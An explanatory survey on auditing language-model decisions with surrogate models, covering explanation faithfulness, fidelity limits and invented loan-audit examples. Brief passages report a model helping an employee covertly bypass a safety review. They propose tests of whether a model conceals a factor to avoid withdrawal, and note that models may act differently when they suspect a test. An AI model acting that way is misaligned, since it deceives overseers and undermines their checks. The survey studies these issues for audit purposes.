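Small changes in wording can matter as much. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much more often models chose a safe option when a problem described gains instead of losses. This difference varied by 7 to 50 percentage points across the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model.

### Counterfactuals that leave the decision unchanged

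A more specific question doesn't always help, because the model may give a precise answer that is wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what would have to change for them to reverse a prediction. For example, a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135 might answer that it would have predicted low risk at 110.

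The researchers checked these answers with tasks simple enough that they could collect the model's prediction for every possible case. In one task, the model predicted from age and education alone whether someone earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 cases, and the full table of predictions showed exactly where the model's answer changed.

When the models could suggest any change, their suggestions reversed the income prediction 97% of the time on average, but usually went much further than necessary. In another task, OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it described the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is correct but gives almost no information about where the model's decision changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient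 change, the suggestions reversed only 36% of the income predictions.

Inconsistency explains few of these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91.4% of the unsuccessful changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question. DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning suggests another cause. In the 30 samples that the researchers read, the model measured the size of each change correctly but did not explicitly try to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the prediction. The question apparently led it to reason about house prices instead of its own decisions. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

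Results for ordinary text are more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open-weight models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the models first had to identify the reasons for their original answer, their explanations became more plausible to people but less accurate about the model. Their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but reversed the answer less often.

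### Agreement can hide an omission

*LAMP* avoids one kind of disagreement by fitting a surrogate to the factors that the target model itself names. It works as follows:

1. The model classifies a text, states a probability, and lists the factors behind its answer with an importance weight for each.
2. The model condenses the lists from several such answers into five factors.
3. The researchers change the weights slightly at random, give them back to the model with the text, and ask for a new probability. They repeat this many times.
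4. They fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

The paper compares this to asking 50 copies of a house-buyer how likely they are to make an offer, where each copy cares slightly more or less about the price or the commute.

The researchers applied the method to film reviews, requests that only sound harmful, and hateful text, using GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. On average, the formulas explained 16% to 42% of the variation in the stated probabilities. With 50 sets of weights, five irrelevant factors would explain about 10% by chance. *LAMP* attributes the low figures partly to texts about which a model was nearly certain, where changing the weights hardly changes the probability.

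The researchers also had a language model rewrite the texts to reflect altered weights, for example by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging". The target model then gave a new probability and new weights. The formulas, applied to these new weights, generally predicted the new probability better than a constant guess did.

These results show that a model's stated probabilities vary somewhat predictably with the factors it names. They don't show that those factors drove the original classification, and *LAMP* presents the method as a test of consistency, not faithfulness. The formula has no term for a factor the model leaves out, so if GPT-3.5 had listed only skills, personality and age for the two nurses, the formula could have fitted well without revealing any effect of gender.

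Explanations can also score high for faithfulness in Matton and colleagues' study while omitting something that influenced the answer. One question described a wheelchair user typing on a laptop and a jogger writing in a notebook, and asked who was productive. GPT-3.5's explanations always cited what the two were doing, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.22), and never their physical abilities, which had a smaller but clear effect (0.13). The faithfulness score was still 0.84. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on this question, although changing any of the three concepts had almost no effect on its answers, because the score is a correlation and depends on the pattern of effects rather than their size.

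A surrogate and an explanation can also make the same mistake. Suppose a model denies loans based on their size, and loan size is correlated with debt. The regression may attribute the denials to debt because of that correlation, and the model may cite debt because it is a conventional reason for denying a loan.

### Checking one gap step by step

In an invented example, a regression and a model's stated reasons disagree about 60 denied loans. According to the regression, the main cause was the neighbourhood's share of minority residents, while the model cited the applicant's debts. An analyst goes through the checks in turn:

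- **Repeated sampling.** The analyst asks for each decision ten times. In 14 cases, the model approves the loan at least three times. The analyst sets these aside as unstable, leaving 46.
- **Margin.** In 12 of the 46 cases, the regression gives debt and neighbourhood almost equal contributions, so it hardly disagrees with the model. This leaves 34.
- **Rewording.** The analyst asks for the reasons in three other ways, and checks that the decisions stay the same when the prompt doesn't ask for reasons. In four cases, the model names the neighbourhood under at least one wording. This leaves 30.
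- **Decorrelated inputs.** In the original applications, houses in minority neighbourhoods were cheaper, and the regression didn't include the value of the house. The analyst writes 500 applications in which the two vary independently and fits a new regression with both. The neighbourhood's weight falls by half, and it remains the largest contribution in only 20 of the 30 cases.

For these 20 cases, the analyst changes one fact at a time and asks for each decision ten more times.

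| Version of the application | Share of answers that deny the loan |
|---|---|
| Original, asked again | 92% |
| Neighbourhood changed to a mostly White one | 63% |
| Debts reduced | 31% |

Finally, the analyst asks the model directly whether it would have approved each loan in the other neighbourhood. The answer is no in all 20 cases, although switching the neighbourhood changed the model's usual decision in seven of them. So a vague first answer can't explain the omission.

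The analyst can conclude that the neighbourhood influenced some of these decisions and that the model's reports left this out. Debt also mattered, and reducing it had the larger effect, so the regression may have been wrong about the main cause. The result doesn't show how common the problem is, because the analyst chose cases where the regression and the reports disagreed. The neighbourhood may also have influenced some of the 40 cases that the analyst set aside.

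### Gaps and deception

The seven wrong answers in this example would mislead a rejected applicant, but they don't show that the model was deceptive. To deceive, the model would have to have an accurate account and give a different one because it misleads. A model with little information about its own decisions would produce the same gap. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, untrained models' reports contained almost no information about whether a cue had changed their answers, so these models may have had nothing accurate to conceal. In Matton and colleagues' study, the GPT models' explanations left out people's identities even when these had no effect. This looks more like a habit of leaving such details out of explanations than an attempt to hide a particular influence.

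Evidence of deception would be stronger if the model omitted a factor only when disclosing it would have consequences. Researchers could first establish that a model accurately reports the neighbourhood's influence when its answer has no consequences. They could then tell it that the lender will withdraw any model that uses this information, and see whether its reports change while its decisions stay the same. They would also need to test the model with irrelevant sentences of similar length in place of this warning, because a change in wording alone might alter the reports.

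## Limits of surrogates as audit evidence

Surrogates can help auditors by exposing influences that a model's own reports leave out. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts 95% of a lending model's held-out decisions. The auditor can conclude that this version of the model, given this prompt and similar applicants, usually decides as the surrogate predicts. That is enough to estimate how many applicants the model will reject next month, choose which cues to test by editing applications, and notice when the model's behaviour changes. The surrogate's accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the same cues, that it will treat other kinds of applicants the same way, or that its decisions are good.

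Even for applicants like these, 95% is an average. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic regressions to a small neural network's predictions around 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided. On new test inputs, the regressions' typical error in predicted probability was about 23 percentage points overall, but 33 among the 4% of test inputs closest to those 50. Compared with always guessing the average, the regressions reduced squared error by 74% overall, but by only 26% among those closest inputs.

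A small bias changes the outcome only for borderline applicants, so an audit should report the surrogate's fidelity on them separately. That figure will often be imprecise. If the surrogate correctly predicts the model's decision for 34 of 40 borderline applicants, its fidelity is 85%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Changed inputs

Fidelity on one set of inputs can be a poor guide to fidelity on another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of this, using small language models trained on strings of brackets such as "([]){}". The models had to predict which bracket closes an earlier one. The researchers simplified the trained models by compressing the numbers that one layer uses to find the matching bracket, in one version to four dimensions.

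On new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, this simplified version made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified version diverged from it considerably. Another simplification made the layer attend to a single earlier bracket. It matched the original except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar arrangements and slightly overestimated how well it handles deeper nesting.

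Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that complete Java code. The gap was largest when the model had to predict words repeated from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified one component, the original and simplified models agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. More deeply nested Java did not visibly change agreement, so not every change of input lowers it.

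These simplifications altered the models' internals, but *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found the same weakness in an ordinary surrogate, a linear formula fitted to a neural network that predicted Californian house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of homes by local income. The formula explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions in that range, but only 29% for the lowest-income tenth of homes. For the highest-income tenth it again explained about 65%, even though the network's own error rose by almost 80%. A surrogate that
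 continues to match a model's predictions equally well therefore doesn't show that the model still works.

A related problem affects newer tools that interpret a language model by breaking its activations down into separate features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that these tools became less faithful on text that differed from the text used to fit them. The researchers' correction did at least as well as retraining the tools, but it needs activations from the new kind of text, so it can't be used before such text is available.

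A model's answer can also depend on the task it is doing when asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death or receiving a sum of money, and fitted a value to each outcome. The models chose in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was typically 2.47 times as high in the highest setting as in the lowest.

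Part of that factor must be noise, because the largest of five estimates always exceeds the smallest. Some individual reversals are more striking. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above averting one death in that region when the setting was a school essay, but in three of the other settings it did so for no region.

Rewording the questions had much less effect. In a related test of how Llama 3.3 70B ranks countries, paraphrasing produced significant changes in 10% of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37%. An auditor who finds the surrogate stable across a few paraphrases has therefore checked the less important kind of variation. Smaller details of a prompt can still matter. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), moving the instruction to give only an answer into a higher-priority message weakened one influence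 on models' decisions by 7.5 percentage points. Adding a probability to the prompt also shifted the error costs that Yamin and colleagues fitted.

Auditors can look for such failures by holding out whole groups instead of random cases, for instance by fitting the surrogate to applications from three states and testing it on a fourth. They can also keep checking the surrogate afterwards against the lender's records. If fidelity falls from 95% to 85%, the surrogate will mispredict about 15 of the next 100 decisions instead of 5. An alarm set at 11 errors would detect this fall about 90% of the time, and would go off about 1% of the time if fidelity had not fallen. But holding out groups covers only the changes that the auditor thought of, and checking the records detects a change only after it has affected applicants.

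### Rare decisions

Suppose a model makes a harmful choice once in 10,000 cases. The chance that a sample of 10,000 decisions contains no such choice is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A surrogate fitted to a sample without the harmful choice has no example to learn from, so it will never predict that choice, yet its fidelity could be as high as 99.99%. If the model makes a million decisions a month, about 100 of them will be harmful.

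A surrogate that matches the model on every case in a modest test may still disagree with it on other cases. If the two disagree on 1% of all cases, there is still a 5% chance that they will agree on all 300 cases in a test (0.99^300). A perfect score on 300 cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only disagreement rates above about 1%. When a test finds no disagreements, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 agreements in a row.

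A surrogate can have higher fidelity than another and still miss every case an audit needs to find. Gajcin and colleagues tested a version of their rules made without the step that checks the labels of grouped concepts. On one set of requests, this version agreed with LlamaGuard 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the full method, but it correctly identified none of the requests that LlamaGuard flagged as harmful.

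Auditors can find harmful choices with fewer tests by concentrating on cases where harm is likely. If one choice in 10,000 is harmful and 90% of the harmful choices occur in a known 1% of cases, the rate within that group is 0.9%, and a random sample of 332 cases from it has a 95% chance of including at least one. The other 10% of the harmful choices are even harder to find, because they occur about once in 99,000 of the remaining cases. The auditor also has to know roughly which cases are likely to be harmful.

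### Cues that nobody recorded

A surrogate can't reveal a cue that is missing from its data, and the cue that affected the decision may be one no auditor would think to record. In one investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because its instructions included a line about being "direct, honest, and bold". In another, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

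A wide gap between fidelity and the noise ceiling can be a sign of a missing cue, but a narrow gap doesn't rule one out. Suppose a lending model denies everyone whose letter mentions a period out of work. The auditor has recorded how long applicants have been in their current job but hasn't read the letters. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 mention a period out of work. Of these, 180 have been in their job for less than two years, compared with 20 of the other 800. A surrogate that denies everyone with less than two years in the job makes 40 errors, so its fidelity is 96%. But an applicant who relied on it, waited two years and then sent the same letter would still be denied.

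The auditor could find the real cue by reading the cases the surrogate got wrong. Half of them are denials, and the letter in each of those cases mentions a period out of work. Deleting that mention and asking the model again would confirm its effect.

Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations extend this kind of search to free text, but they can test only causes that the investigating model proposes and that an edit can isolate. For example, the researchers note that if a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down, no simple edit can reveal the suspicion. A surrogate fitted to test cases might therefore describe only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Karvonen and colleagues also note that some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit, so nobody knows how accurate a predictor could be.

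### Different surrogates with the same fidelity

Even when the data include the right cues, several surrogates may fit equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). His example was choosing the best five of 30 variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many will usually fit within 1% of the best one.

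In this invented example, a model decides on 1,000 loan applications:

| Applicants | Number | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| High debts, mostly minority neighbourhood | 350 | 335 |
| High debts, mostly White neighbourhood | 50 | 25 |
| Low debts, mostly minority neighbourhood | 50 | 25 |
| Low debts, mostly White neighbourhood | 550 | 15 |

One decision tree denies everyone with high debts and approves everyone else. Another denies everyone in a mostly minority neighbourhood. Each matches 920 of the AI model's 1,000 decisions, so both have a fidelity of 92%. The first describes an ordinary lending rule, while the second suggests illegal discrimination.

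A tree that tests both cues can't do better than 92% either, so a program that looks for the smallest tree with the highest fidelity would stop at one cue. This would be a mistake, because the table shows that denials vary with both. Among applicants with low debts, the model denied half of those in minority neighbourhoods and 3% of the others. Debts make just as large a difference among applicants in White neighbourhoods. Only the 100 applicants on whom the trees disagree can distinguish between the two accounts, so the auditor should collect more such cases, preferably by changing one cue at a time.

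With more cues, the choice of surrogate can depend on chance. Burger fitted local linear surrogates to a model trained on six facts from census records, and compared which fact was most important in each explanation for 250 people. Drawing a new sample of similar people changed the most important fact in 8% of cases. Shuffling values between the sampled people changed it in 16% to 20% of cases, while the surrogates' average error on held-out people stayed almost the same.

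Explanations of a model's internals have the same problem. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), one method for finding the components a model uses for a language task was as faithful as others, but it selected none of the attention heads (components that relate words to one another) in the standard account of that task.

*Pando* (2026) scored an inferred rule both on its accuracy in held-out cases and on whether it named the right input fields. This second score was possible because the models had been trained to follow particular rules. An auditor of a real lender does not know the right fields. Comparing several good surrogates reduces the risk of picking a misleading one, but another that nobody fitted might support a different conclusion. An audited company could also present a surrogate that makes its system look better than it is, so auditors should fit their own.

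### Free text and long tasks

Nearly all the evidence about surrogates comes from tasks with a few possible answers and, usually, a fixed list of cues. Chlenski and colleagues kept to such tasks for two reasons. With two options, a single number can summarise how strongly a model leans towards one. And companies that sell access to their models reveal, at best, probabilities for only the few most likely next fragments of text, so for open-ended answers many of the probabilities needed for a comparison would be missing.

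When an AI agent spends 200 steps repairing a program, its input at each step includes what it has read and written so far, and its next action could be almost any command, so neither the cues nor the options are fixed. A surrogate that predicted each step with 99% accuracy would get all 200 right only 13% of the time, assuming that its errors were independent and that it received the agent's actual input before each step. If it instead forecast the whole run in advance, its errors would also compound, as they do in cloned agents.

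Auditors can turn such work into questions with fixed answers, such as whether the agent opened a file outside its project. A language model can answer the question for thousands of transcripts, and a regression can then relate the answers to features of the task. But when the event is rare, the language model's false reports can far outnumber its correct ones. If the agent opens a forbidden file in 1 of 10,000 transcripts, and the language model wrongly flags 3% of the others, about 300 of every 301 flags will be false.

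Such questions also tend to cover one action at a time, while the harm may come from a combination of actions. An agent might have good reasons to read a customer's file and to email a supplier, and still do harm by putting the file's contents in the email.

### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong about some decisions. A surrogate with 90% fidelity mispredicts one in ten of the model's decisions, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those.

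Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to its scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because COMPAS appears to use age in a nonlinear way, and a formula that represents the effect of age badly can make part of that effect look like an effect of race. As an alternative, Rudin points to a rule a few lines long that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences, and predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

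Rudin wants developers to train simple rules on real outcomes, and Eshbaugh's results support this. They show that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still be a poor replacement for the model. For medical insurance, a linear surrogate explained 92% of the variation in a neural network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear regression trained directly on the costs explained 78% of their variation, and the network explained 87%.

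The usual reply to Rudin is that general-purpose models often have no readable substitute, since no short rule can interpret an applicant's letter or repair a program. Rudin's argument is strongest when a decision depends on a modest number of recorded facts, as in the mortgage applications that Agarwal and colleagues used. If a ten-line tree reproduces nearly all of a language model's loan decisions, the lender should have to justify using the language model at all. Where letters matter, a language model could extract facts from them and a readable formula could make the decision. The extraction would still be opaque, but an auditor could check the extracted facts against the letters. When work can't be divided this way, explanation after the fact may be the only kind available, and Rudin's objection is then a reason to state the explanation's error rate.

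### What an audit report should disclose

Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the plausibility of generated inputs and the stability of the explanation separately, because a single score would require deciding how much each matters in a given application. The generated inputs need describing because they can be impossible. When Burger added random noise to five facts in census records, 73% of the resulting records had impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Drawing whole records from similar real people avoided this. Trhlik and colleagues also ask evaluators to report the settings in which they tested a model.

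A report on a lending model might contain the following entries, all invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, settings, dates and full prompts |
| Inputs | 2,400 real applications, 600 of them held out, and 600 that the auditor wrote |
| Cues | 14 recorded facts, with nothing from the applicants' letters |
| Majority baseline | 70% |
| Noise ceiling | 95%, from asking about each held-out case ten times |
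| Held-out fidelity | 91% overall, 97% for approvals and 78% for denials |
| Fidelity on changed inputs | 84% in a new state, 80% with a different prompt |
| Other surrogates | Three trees within one point, two of which test the neighbourhood first |
| Rare decisions | No loan above the legal limit in 3,000 cases, which rules out only rates above 0.1% |
| Predictions from stated reasoning | 83% on the same held-out cases, 92% when combined with the surrogate |

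The surrogate gains 21 of the 25 points between the baseline and the ceiling, and predictions from the model's stated reasoning gain 13. This average hides the surrogate's weakness in predicting denials. The model denied 180 of the 600 applicants, and the surrogate predicted approval for 40 of those 180. Applicants are most likely to challenge denials, and the surrogate can't explain these 40.
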